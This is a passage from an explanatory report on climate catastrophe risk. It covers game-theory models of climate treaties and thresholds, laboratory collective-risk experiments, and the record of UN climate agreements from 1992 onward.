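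Halstead accepts that such a path exists but considers each step weak. Climate change would have to damage farming badly enough to cause civil conflict, which would then have to draw in other states. Estimates of the probability of such a chain are very sensitive to the chance assumed for each step. Nobody knows these chances well enough to choose between 10 and 20 per cent, yet for a chain of three steps that difference would raise the overall chance from 1 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000.

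Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, object to treating climate change as a separate risk. They would instead ask how much it adds to the total risk from all causes. In their view, 3°C of warming might be manageable in a cooperative world with little inequality, and catastrophic in one divided by war and mistrust. This fits the historical evidence, but it makes a single probability harder to interpret. If a drought and a trade war together caused a famine that neither would have caused alone, there would be no clear way to determine how much each contributed.

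The estimates also depend on whether adaptation keeps pace with the damage. Halstead cites economic models in which 4°C of warming causes harm equal to about 5 per cent of global output, while some other methods give 25 per cent. Average income is likely to grow by several hundred per cent this century. If it would otherwise triple, a 5 per cent loss would leave it at 2.85 times today's level and a 25 per cent loss at 2.25 times. In food projections, higher yields likewise more than make up for climate damage, even at 4°C.

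That reasoning is sound for gradual damage to a working economy, although Halstead notes that some poor countries could still end up worse off than today. It is less convincing for abrupt change because, as Halstead acknowledges, the economic models omit tipping points and do not explicitly include climate's effect on growth. Segall and Margetts add that Halstead examined heat, food, sea level and conflict one at a time, whereas they could strain the same governments at once. Abrupt change would also leave less time to adapt. About 230 million people live less than a metre above the high-tide line, but most estimates of ice loss give them many decades to move or build defences. Farmers in north-western Europe would have far less time if temperatures fell by 1°C every decade.

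Halstead considers an AMOC collapse separately and expects "potentially dire humanitarian implications" if it weakened the monsoons. The report puts the chance of a collapse at 1–5 per cent for 4°C of warming and warns that models probably understate it. The report predates the model runs to 2300, which are a reason to raise Halstead's estimate of the risk of severe famine but do not show that such a famine would end civilisation.

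The remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give effects that no one has modelled. A model that leaves out war provides no evidence about whether war is likely. Beard and Kemp point out that researchers have studied warming of 3°C and above less than its probability and impact would justify, partly because the Paris Agreement directed attention to 1.5°C and 2°C. This gap is a good reason to distrust very low estimates such as 1 in 100,000, but it does not support any particular higher estimate, including 1 in 100.

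The case for early action does not depend on settling this, because a catastrophe can justify action without being existential. A 1 per cent chance of losing a tenth of the world's population means about eight million expected deaths, the same as a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everyone alive today. Extinction would be far worse for people who also count the lives of future generations, which is why Ord and Halstead concentrate on it. But the risk of a famine affecting hundreds of millions of people is reason enough for a government to cut emissions or store grain, and the evidence for that risk is much stronger than the evidence for extinction.

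## Game theory: why treaties attract few strong commitments, and what a catastrophic threshold changes

Governments as a group have good reason to prevent a famine on that scale, but each has an incentive to free-ride on the others' emission cuts. Economists study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. Their models help explain which treaties can last when every state is free to leave, and whether the threat of a catastrophe would make states cooperate.

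### A treaty among ten countries

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of 10, and each cut gives every country a benefit of 3. A country that cuts alone pays 10 and gets back 3, so none does. If all ten cut, each receives 30, pays 10 and gains 20. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma because each country does best by not cutting, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone cut.

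Nobody can force states to join a treaty and stay in it, though a treaty could solve the problem if someone could. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore asked what treaties can achieve without outside enforcement. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the standard model, countries first decide whether to join. Members then do what is best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

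| Countries that cut | Gain to each that cuts | Gain to each that doesn't | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 180 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 200 |

The only stable treaty that produces any cuts has four members. If one of them left, the other three would stop cutting because they would lose by continuing, and the country that left would lose its gain of 2. A fifth country would gain 5 by joining but gets 12 by staying out. Larger treaties are unstable because a country can leave while the rest keep cutting. In a ten-country treaty, each member gains 20 but could gain 27 by leaving. The four-member treaty produces a total gain of 80 out of a possible 200, and 72 of the 80 goes to the six countries that make no cuts.

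The nine could threaten to stop cutting emissions if anyone left, but the threat isn't believable because carrying it out would lower each one's payoff by 17. Barrett's second model, in which countries face the same choice repeatedly, excludes threats that the remaining countries would rather not carry out when the time came. It also predicts that treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

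Larger potential gains can make a treaty smaller. If each cut gave every country 6 instead of 3, two members would be enough to make cutting worthwhile, and no others would join. The total gain would be 100 out of a possible 500. If each cut gave only 1.1, all ten countries would join, but the total gain would be just 10. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) notes the same pattern in other models, which sustain full cooperation among more than three countries only when it is hardly better than no cooperation.

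The exact figure of four depends on strong assumptions. The countries are identical, each either cuts emissions or doesn't, there is only one treaty, and no country pays another to join. Members keep their promises for as long as they belong. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) puts the stable number at two or three when countries can choose how much to cut and each further cut costs more. In most models, treaties without penalties for outsiders have few members or require little of them.

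In these models, countries acting alone still do something to cut emissions. In a simple version of Nordhaus's model, each country charges its own emitters for the share of the damage that falls at home, which is roughly its share of world output. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a fifth of world output would charge $5. The average price across real countries is about 12 per cent of the efficient level.

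### A catastrophe with a known threshold

The incentives change if a catastrophe will cost every country 50 unless at least eight of them cut. If seven are already cutting, the eighth cut is worth 3 + 50 = 53 to the country that makes it, far more than its cost of 10. Eight countries cutting is therefore an equilibrium, a situation in which no country can do better by changing its own choice. The eight gain 14 each and the other two gain 24. But nobody cutting, which leaves every country with a loss of 50, is also an equilibrium, because one cut alone would not prevent the catastrophe.

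The prisoners' dilemma has become a coordination game, in which a country wants to do its part if it expects enough others to do theirs. Treaties are well suited to this. One could, for example, take effect only after eight countries had ratified it, so that none would risk cutting emissions in vain. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". The countries would still have to settle which two could avoid cutting. In Barrett's model, however, they can choose how much to cut, so all take part and share the burden equally.

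A catastrophic threshold removes the prisoners' dilemma only if the loss from crossing it is large enough. In Barrett's numerical example with 20 countries, preventing the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50 units, but a single country has reason to do its full share only if it would lose at least 421. Between those figures, the countries are still in a prisoners' dilemma.

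Uncertainty about the size of the loss makes no difference in this model. If the catastrophe were equally likely to cause a loss of 20 or 80, the average would still be 50 and the countries would make the same choices. Disagreement about how many people an AMOC collapse would harm is therefore not in itself an obstacle to a treaty, provided governments expect a large loss on average.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

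Suppose instead that the number of cuts needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each extra cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 to every country. With the ordinary benefit of 3, a cut is worth 8 to the country that makes it, but costs that country 10. So no country cuts and the catastrophe is certain, although ten cuts would have prevented it.

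A treaty would help only a little. Two members would each get 16 for a cost of 10, so by the earlier reasoning the treaty would stop growing at two members, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 80 per cent. This treaty is smaller than the four-member one that countries would form with no catastrophe to fear, an oddity that comes from the fixed cost of a cut. Barrett shows more generally that an uncertain threshold can increase the amount countries ought to cut and still leave them acting as if there were no such danger.

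Better knowledge could restore cooperation if it narrowed the range enough. Suppose the countries learned that they needed at least four cuts, with every number from four to ten equally likely. Within that range, an extra cut would be worth 3 + 50/7, or about 10.1, just above its cost, so all ten countries cutting would be an equilibrium.

In Barrett's 20-country example, wide uncertainty about the threshold greatly raises the loss needed to make countries eliminate the risk. The loss needed is 421 when countries know that the threshold is 600 units of cuts. Under the paper's formula for each country's best choice, it rises to 10,950 when the threshold could be anywhere between 450 and 750. Barrett also reports a loss of 8,703 for a threshold between 590 and 610, which suggests that even slight uncertainty would stop countries from eliminating the risk. That figure appears to be a mistake,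 because under the same formula a loss of 590 would be enough.

The temperature at which the climate would cross a catastrophic threshold is very uncertain, with a range of more than 6°C for the AMOC alone. Barrett considered whether early-warning signals could narrow such a range, but they are unreliable and appear only near a threshold, when little time is left and fast emissions cuts cost more.

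The model assumes that governments weigh a possible loss by its expected value. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of an extreme catastrophe could justify almost any expense. Barrett observes that a government with such preferences would cut emissions as fast as it could without waiting for others, so it would not need a treaty. Few governments behave that way. The experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* support the model's predictions for both known and unknown thresholds (see the section on laboratory experiments).

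### Consensus and weak penalties

The rules of the UN talks make cooperation harder still. Most other environmental conventions allow a majority vote, at least as a last resort, but COP decisions always need consensus, as Depledge (2024) explains in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*. Suppose one of the ten countries exports oil and gets only 0.5 from each cut. If all ten cut, it would end up 5 worse off, so it would veto the treaty even though each of the other nine would gain 20. The nine could exempt it or pay it 6 to agree, but then each of them would have a reason to demand the same.

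Majority voting would remove the veto, but countries could still free-ride. If the oil exporter lost the vote, it could ignore the decision or leave the treaty, saving 10 and losing 0.5. Willing countries could instead set stricter rules among themselves. Fabre (2026) proposes a coalition within the Paris system whose members would, among other things, refuse to buy emission credits from any country that misses its own pledge.

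A member of the ten-country treaty saves 10 and loses 3 by not cutting emissions, so only a penalty above 7 would deter it. The Paris Agreement has no comparable penalty. According to *The Paris Agreement Turns 10* (Kustova, Dietz and colleagues, 2025), it relies on transparency, procedural rules and soft peer pressure. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, because a country could otherwise avoid the penalty by not joining.

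Trade restrictions can punish countries that stay out of a treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, non-members lost trade with members, and this helped turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. Barrett doubted that restrictions strong enough to do the same for the climate would be credible or legitimate, and recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

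### Climate clubs

Nordhaus was more hopeful about trade penalties. In the proposed climate club, every member charges at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide and puts the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it doesn't depend on the carbon content of the goods. A charge on carbon content, such as the EU's border charge (see the section on markets), puts less pressure on other countries because most emissions come from goods and activities that aren't traded internationally. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates.

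Nordhaus simulated whether 15 regions would join a climate club under four carbon prices and tariffs on non-members of zero to 10 per cent. No region joined when the tariff was zero.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emission cut if every region joins | Tariff that secures nearly all the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% |
| $25 | 18% | 3% |
| $50 | 36% | 5% |
| $100 | 72% | None up to 10% brings in every region |

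Without a tariff, joining a $25 club would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year. With a 4 per cent tariff and all the other rich countries as members, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside than outside.

The club works best at the lowest target carbon prices. With a target of $100, many regions would rather pay the tariff than cut emissions, and at medium tariffs the average global carbon price ends up lower than with a $50 target. If every region joined a club with a $50 target, emissions would fall by about a third, which would slow the approach to a climate threshold but not stop it. Nordhaus's cost figures date from 2011, and cheaper clean technology would make deeper cuts easier to sustain.

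The results also assume that outsiders do not retaliate. In the model, a country profits from the tariffs it levies, which account for $36.7 billion of the American gain. That income would shrink as more countries joined, and a trade war could turn it into a loss. Nordhaus wants to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the amendments would also need wide agreement.

Without those profits, a club would be hard to start. In the ten-country example, suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 1. A country that joins then pays 10 to gain 3 and avoid the tariffs, so joining is worthwhile only if the club already has at least eight members. A club of ten would hold together, but a club of five would lose members.

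A club would also put most pressure on countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels. Across all the versions with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 per cent and the EU in 83 per cent, but India joined in only 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. South Africa often lost whether it joined or not, because it had to pay for either expensive cuts or tariffs. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rose. Chen and Zeckhauser, in *Collective action in an asymmetric world*, consider international public goods particularly hard to supply when countries differ greatly.

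A club could pay reluctant countries to join instead of punishing them. The four members of the stable treaty could each offer an outsider 2 to cut. The outsider would receive 8 for a net cost of 7, and each member would gain 3 from the extra cut for its 2. If they made this offer to all six outsiders, every country would cut. But the six would end up with 28 each and the four founders with only 8 each, so every country would have a reason to wait for an offer. In the simulations in *Side payments*, the payments come to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Nordhaus excludes such payments because countries could keep forming new majorities to divide the money differently.

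### Is free-riding the real obstacle?

All these models treat a country as a single actor that weighs national costs and benefits. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger objected in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that the main conflict is inside countries, between groups that gain from climate policy and groups that lose from it. Suppose cutting emissions would cost a country 10 and bring it 12 in cleaner air and cheaper energy, but the whole cost would fall on coal companies with enough influence to block the law. The country would not cut emissions, and free-riding would not be the reason, because the cut would benefit the country whatever other countries did.

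Aklin and Mildenberger took the free-riding theory to predict that countries match their policies to those of others and do little without an agreement to limit free-riding. Their review of actual policies supported neither prediction. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that the standard models don't imply either prediction, so the test was uninformative. The examples above support their reply. In the ten-country game, not cutting is best whatever the others do, so no country has a reason to reciprocate. In Nordhaus's model, countries take some action without any agreement.

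In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) argued that evidence for free-riding was still missing. They have a point, because a theory that predicts only "too little" action is hard to test. Researchers would first have to agree on how much action is enough, and then separate the effect of free-riding from that of domestic opposition.

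*Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) tested a narrower idea found in many models, that countries do less when others do more. In data on climate laws in 199 countries and the EU from 1990 to 2024, countries instead passed more laws after a year in which others had passed more, even allowing for each country's own trend. Two separate measures of policy strictness gave the same result. Melnick suggests that governments learn from one another, so when a country invests heavily in clean energy, others infer that it expects the investment to pay off.

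American presidential elections provided a second test. If countries made up for one another's inaction, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020. There was no clear change after Trump's victory, but after Biden's, the chance that a country would adopt a climate law in a given month rose by 7 percentage points, compared with an average of 12 per cent. The estimate uses about four years of data on each side of the election, so the pandemic and a new round of Paris pledges may explain some of the rise, though the rise remained when Melnick controlled for time trends.

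These findings are good evidence that action in one country does not generally discourage action elsewhere, but they are not evidence that countries do enough. Melnick counted laws and measured their strictness, not the resulting emissions. Countries could also copy one another's policies while all ignoring most of the harm they did abroad.

Pledges are weaker evidence. *Does the world free ride on US pledges to reduce greenhouse gas* puts the cuts pledged by the rest of the world at 2.5 to 10.8 times those pledged by the United States. But other countries together emit several times as much as the United States, so the ratio could fall in that range even if none of them responded to American policy.

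Free-riding and domestic conflict can also occur together. Domestic politics determines which costs and benefits a government takes seriously, and the government may then ignore how its emissions cuts benefit other countries. A club tariff might act on both problems, since it would give exporters a reason to lobby for the climate policies that coal companies oppose.

### What this means for acting without a treaty

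If free-riding is the main obstacle, a city can be expected to cut even less than its country. By Nordhaus's rule, a city with a thousandth of world output would charge its emitters 2.5 cents for a tonne that does $25 of damage worldwide. In the ten-country example, a local benefit of 8 from cleaner air would be enough to make every country cut on its own, because each cut would then be worth 11 to the country making it and cost only 10. Without any local benefit, countries would also cut on their own if the cost fell below 3. On this diagnosis, an early mover can help most by making cuts cheaper for everyone else. But knowledge that lowers costs everywhere is itself a public good, so cities and firms will tend to invest too little in it.

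If the main obstacle is domestic conflict, local action could change the politics as well as reduce emissions. A region that builds a wind industry gains workers and investors who will defend climate policy in national elections. But a coal-mining region can use the same local powers to delay change. Decentralised action would then be weakest in some of the places with the most emissions to cut.

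Learning gives small actors more influence than their emissions would suggest, because a successful project can persuade others that the investment pays, although a failed one can discourage them. Early movers may also do better to make unconditional promises. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries and found that a government's pledge increased public support for ambitious policy abroad only if it was unconditional. The experiments did not test whether governments then changed their policies.

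The value of a few early cuts also depends on how precisely countries know the threshold. If the world needed exactly eight cuts, three countries acting alone would not prevent the catastrophe unless five more followed. If any number from one to ten were equally likely, the same three cuts would lower the chance of catastrophe from 100 to 70 per cent, even if nobody followed. The uncertainty that makes a strong treaty difficult also allows partial action to reduce the danger, though most of it would remain in this example.

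## Laboratory experiments: whether groups cooperate to avoid a shared disaster

Game theory predicts that countries would cooperate to avoid a catastrophe if they knew exactly where its threshold lay, and that cooperation would mostly collapse if they didn't. Researchers can't test this on countries, so they test it on small groups of people playing games for real money.

### The collective-risk game

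Most of the experiments build on a game that Milinski and colleagues (2008) introduced in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Students played in groups of six, and each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account and then saw what the others had paid. If the account reached €120, the players kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version. Ten groups played each version.

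| Chance of loss if the group fails | Each player's earnings if all pay €20 | Average earnings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Self-interest explains much of this pattern. When the risk was 10 per cent, players did better on average by keeping their money, and at 50 per cent paying was no better on average than gambling. The real failure of cooperation came at 90 per cent, where half the groups missed a target that would have left each member with, on average, five times as much as if nobody had paid.

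Free-riders can cause such failures. If one player pays nothing, the other five can still reach the target by paying €24 each. They keep €16 while the free-rider keeps €40, but refusing would probably cost them everything. If three players pay nothing, the other three must pay all their money to reach the target. Milinski and Innocenti found this pattern among 540 students in Nottingham in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*. Fair players usually made up the shortfall, but groups with too many free-riders failed. They call the free-riders "extortioners", which may be too strong, since the label covers anyone who paid less than the equal share of £20 in total, including a player who paid £18.

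The same experiment tested whether smaller losses along the way would make groups cooperate. In two of the three versions, groups that had fallen behind schedule lost money every second round, to simulate extreme weather. Contributions rose before some of these rounds and then fell again. The groups reached the final target no more often than groups that faced no such losses.

### Known and unknown thresholds

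In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the predictions about thresholds with 400 students. Each member of a ten-person group could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip the group bought paid each member €0.05, representing the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. In the basic version, each member lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips, so the €0.10 chips alone were not enough. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

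When the players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the disaster. In ten of these 20 groups, the players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded, as the theory predicts. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of the 20 groups avoided the disaster. Four of them reduced its probability to between 80 and 93 per cent, but it still occurred in all four.

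In the next experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) kept the average threshold at 150 and varied the range around it to find the point at which cooperation returns. As in the ten-country example, a player gains by contributing an expensive chip only if the range is narrow enough, in this case narrower than 15.8 chips. In a range 10 chips wide, one chip lowers the chance of disaster by a tenth. That is worth €1.50 to each player, which together with the usual €0.05 more than covers the chip's cost.

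| Threshold | Value of an extra chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same games. If so, only the middle three rows are new evidence. Those rows fit the theory well, since cooperation broke down between a range of 10 and a range of 20, and the predicted line lies between the two.

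The theory was worse at predicting how much people would give. It implied that players facing a wide range would buy nothing. In 2012, their groups proposed targets of about 166 chips and pledged about 157, but bought almost 80 on average, too few to matter. Many players bought all ten cheap chips and no expensive ones.

A real early-warning signal would arrive after years of uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) imitated this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. In their experiment, 240 people in Australia played the ten-round game in groups of six, with a 90 per cent loss if their group missed the target. Some groups knew the target was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these groups unexpectedly learned a narrower range after five rounds.

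| Information about the target | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of success also rose, from 42 to 61 per cent, but with ten groups in each version this could be luck. Even after the narrow warning, only two groups in ten reached $132, the amount that would have removed all risk. A group that gave $120 could have reached it if each member had given another $2. Each member would then have kept $18 for certain, instead of having an even chance of keeping $20 or $2.

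Wide uncertainty reduced cooperation less here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, perhaps because players could watch one another contribute over ten rounds. The theory predicted that the groups with no warning would give about $11 in total, but they gave nine times as much.

Cooperation returned when the uncertainty was about 3 per cent either side of the average threshold in one study and 10 per cent in the other, so the two don't give a general rule for how precise a warning must be. The required precision also depends on the stakes. If Barrett and Dannenberg had doubled the loss to €30, their dividing line would have moved from 15.8 to 31.6 chips. But the published range for the AMOC's threshold, 1.4–8°C, is proportionally far wider than any range at which cooperation returned.

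### Rich and poor players

Countries also differ in wealth and in how much they have already emitted. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added these differences to the six-player game with a 50 per cent risk of loss. In the equal version, a computer took €2 from every player in each of the first three rounds. In the unequal version, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the others, so three players entered the fourth round with €28 and three with €40. In half of the games, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they meant to pay.

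| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With so few groups, the effect of inequality alone is uncertain. If inequality made no difference, a drop from five successes to two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in six. The evidence that pledges help is somewhat stronger, since groups succeeded in 13 of 20 games with pledges and 7 of 20 without them.

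Inequality could be an obstacle because the poor gained nothing on average from success unless the rich paid more. If everyone paid another €14, a poor player would end with €14, the same as the average from gambling, while a rich player would end with €26 instead of an average of €20. In the groups that succeeded, the rich did pay more, and they did so early. They gave €3.17 on average in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed, and by the end rich and poor had each paid about €20. Early generosity may have encouraged the others, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so it may also just be a sign of a cooperative group.

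The players' views of what was fair tended to favour their own interests. Ninety per cent of the poor thought the rich should pay more, but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed. Later experiments suggest that the poor often contribute more than their share. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), players received between €20 and €60, and those with less gave a larger proportion of their money. Poorer players also gave a higher proportion in *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023), and the amounts people considered fair would not have added up to the target.

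### Pledges, grades and penalties

Pledges in Tavoni and colleagues' games helped players coordinate on a target they all knew, but states under the Paris Agreement have to make pledges without knowing where the dangerous thresholds are. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) describes a game closer to that situation. Five players had 100 chips between them, most of them expensive. If they contributed 50 or fewer, each lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. The players chose a group target, made individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

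The reviews changed what the 195 students promised more than what they did. Pledges rose in all three versions, and targets rose significantly in two of them. Contributions rose most, by 19 per cent, when players knew that the grading would come at the end, and the average probability of disaster fell from 84 to 62 per cent. Barrett and Dannenberg call this effect relatively small. A fall that large would be valuable if it were real, but it had about an 11 per cent chance of arising by luck, so the experiment is stronger evidence that review does no harm than that it works.

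One or two free-riders were usually enough to make a group fail. The six groups that made disaster certain had an average of 1.7 players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, while the 11 most successful groups had one such player in total. Other players responded by giving less in the second stage.

Fining players who exceed their pledges doesn't help if they can choose easy pledges. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025), groups of three chose how much to produce over 18 rounds. Producing more earned more but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that wiped out the round's earnings. Players could pledge a limit, vote on the group's pledges and then decide whether to join the agreement. Some versions fined members for each unit above their pledge, some had players rate one another, and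 some did both. "Decentralised" here describes agreements like the Paris Agreement, in which each party sets its own target.

The group would have done best if each player had produced 19.2 units, and purely selfish players would have produced 25.8. Average output was between 23.2 and 24.0 in all six versions, including those without pledges. Between 67 and 89 per cent of players joined the agreements, and members kept their pledges in at least 90 per cent of their decisions. But the average pledge was to produce no more than 25 to 26 units, which was more than players produced without any agreement. Fines improved compliance but did not reduce output, as the theory had predicted. The fact that countries have met their pledges is therefore weak evidence that the pledges have reduced emissions.

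### Benefits for a later generation

In all these games the people who paid also received the benefit, usually the same day. In an experiment described in the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), Jacquet and colleagues varied when the benefit arrived and who received it. Groups of six that collected €120 secured an extra €45 per player. When the researchers paid it the next day, seven of ten groups succeeded, and when they paid it seven weeks later, four of ten did. In a third version the €45 went into planting oak trees, which would benefit people decades later, and none of the 11 groups succeeded. Edge's *DELAYED GRATIFICATION HURTS CLIMATE CHANGE COOPERATION* reports that one of these groups reached €116.

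The oak-tree version changed who benefited as well as when, so it doesn't isolate the effect of delay. A selfish player had no reason to pay towards the trees, yet these groups collected €57 on average, which was nearly €10 per person but less than half the target.

Voting can make such generosity more effective. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues devised a game in which each group can use up a resource or leave it for the next group. The Harvard Gazette (2014) reported that letting players vote on how much to take preserved the resource for later groups. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the test with 415 people online. Five players could each take up to 20 units from a pool of 100, which refilled for the next five only if they took no more than 40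 in total. Under voting, each player received the median of the five proposals.

Suppose the players want 5, 8, 8, 20 and 20 units. If each takes what they want, the total is 61 and the pool is gone, but if they vote, each gets 8, the total is 40 and the pool survives. Voting preserved the pool far more reliably than individual choice, even when players knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50. It worked by restraining players like the two who wanted 20, and Hauser and colleagues found that it was effective only when it bound everyone. A city or country can bind its residents by law, but the UN climate talks have no comparable power over states.

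### Local and global punishment

Punishment can also restrain free-riders. In earlier experiments that Del Ponte and colleagues review, fines large enough to remove the gain from free-riding increased contributions, while smaller fines had mixed results. Most such experiments tested punishment within a single small group, so they provide little direct evidence on whether many local institutions would work better than one global one.

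The best-known comparison of local and global institutions is *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013), a computer simulation with no human players. Members of the simulated population tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some contribute, some free-ride, and some contribute and also pay for an institution that fines free-riders. Local institutions, which a few willing members can start, led to widespread cooperation, especially when perceived risk was low. A global institution increased cooperation only slightly, and it needs support across the whole population.

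This is a possible mechanism for decentralised action, but the model leaves out a large part of the climate problem, which is that countries share one atmosphere. Each simulated group avoids its own disaster by reaching its own target. A real region that punished all its free-riders would still suffer if others kept emitting. The simulated free-riders also can't escape the fines by leaving, whereas Del Ponte and colleagues' players could.

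Simulated and real players can behave differently. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, another simulation study, found that players do better by contributing early when losses are uncertain and can recur, but the students who faced recurring losses in Nottingham mostly raised their contributions only when a deadline was near.

### From students to states

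An experiment can show whether a rule changes behaviour when everything else stays the same, but not how often countries would succeed. Even similar games give different success rates. With a 50 per cent risk, one group in ten reached the target in the 2008 experiment, compared with five in ten in Tavoni and colleagues' equal version without pledges. Its three opening rounds of compulsory fair payments may have helped, or the difference may be partly chance.

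The sums at stake were small, but players in the six-player game were asked to give half their money, a far larger share than most estimates of what cutting emissions would cost the world. Governments might therefore find it easier to cooperate than the students did. But there are nearly 200 governments, and they disagree about what counts as a fair effort, whereas each player could see exactly what the other five had paid.

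Negotiators also act for other people. Milinski and Innocenti cite an earlier experiment in which players represented groups, and those who exploited others' contributions did best for themselves and their groups. Voters may reward negotiators who do the same. But negotiators can talk at length, while most players in the experiments exchanged only numbers. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), letting players express their mood and expectations improved the results, although committed free-riders ignored the messages.

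Most of the games last under an hour, too short for habits or reputations to develop. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* draws on two longer experiments in Spain, in which groups of six played one round a day for 28 days. Szekely and colleagues, who ran the first, found that a higher risk of disaster strengthened the players' shared sense of how much each ought to give. This gives some reason for optimism about neighbours who deal with each other repeatedly, though four weeks is much shorter than the decades over which climate policy runs.

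The games also leave out most of the local benefits of cutting emissions. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, a player who spent €1 on an expensive chip got only €0.05 back unless the chip helped prevent the disaster. The experiments are therefore most informative about cuts that are expensive for whoever makes them, and much less informative about the cheap or profitable cuts that local action usually starts with.

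## The record of the climate treaties from 1992 to 2026

States have negotiated over the climate for more than three decades, and their record tests cooperation between states more directly than games played by students do. They have tried legally binding targets, voluntary pledges and a mixture of the two.

### From Rio to Dubai

| Year | Step | What it asked of states | Binding limit on emissions? |
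|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | UNFCCC | Report emissions; rich countries aim to return to 1990 levels by 2000 | No |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Industrialised countries cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, in 2008–2012 | Yes, for those countries |
| 2009–2010 | Copenhagen Accord and Cancún Agreements | Rich and poor countries list their own pledges for 2020 | No |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | Every state submits a pledge, reports on it and renews it every five years | No |
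| 2023 | Dubai decision | Contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems | No |

The United States insisted that the 1992 aim not be legally binding, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. The Kyoto Protocol was the only agreement that set legal limits on emissions, and it set none for developing countries. The US Senate had voted 95–0 against any such arrangement a few months before the protocol was adopted, and no president ever asked it to ratify the protocol. A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty. Canada, which was far above its target, left the protocol in 2012 and avoided the penalty.

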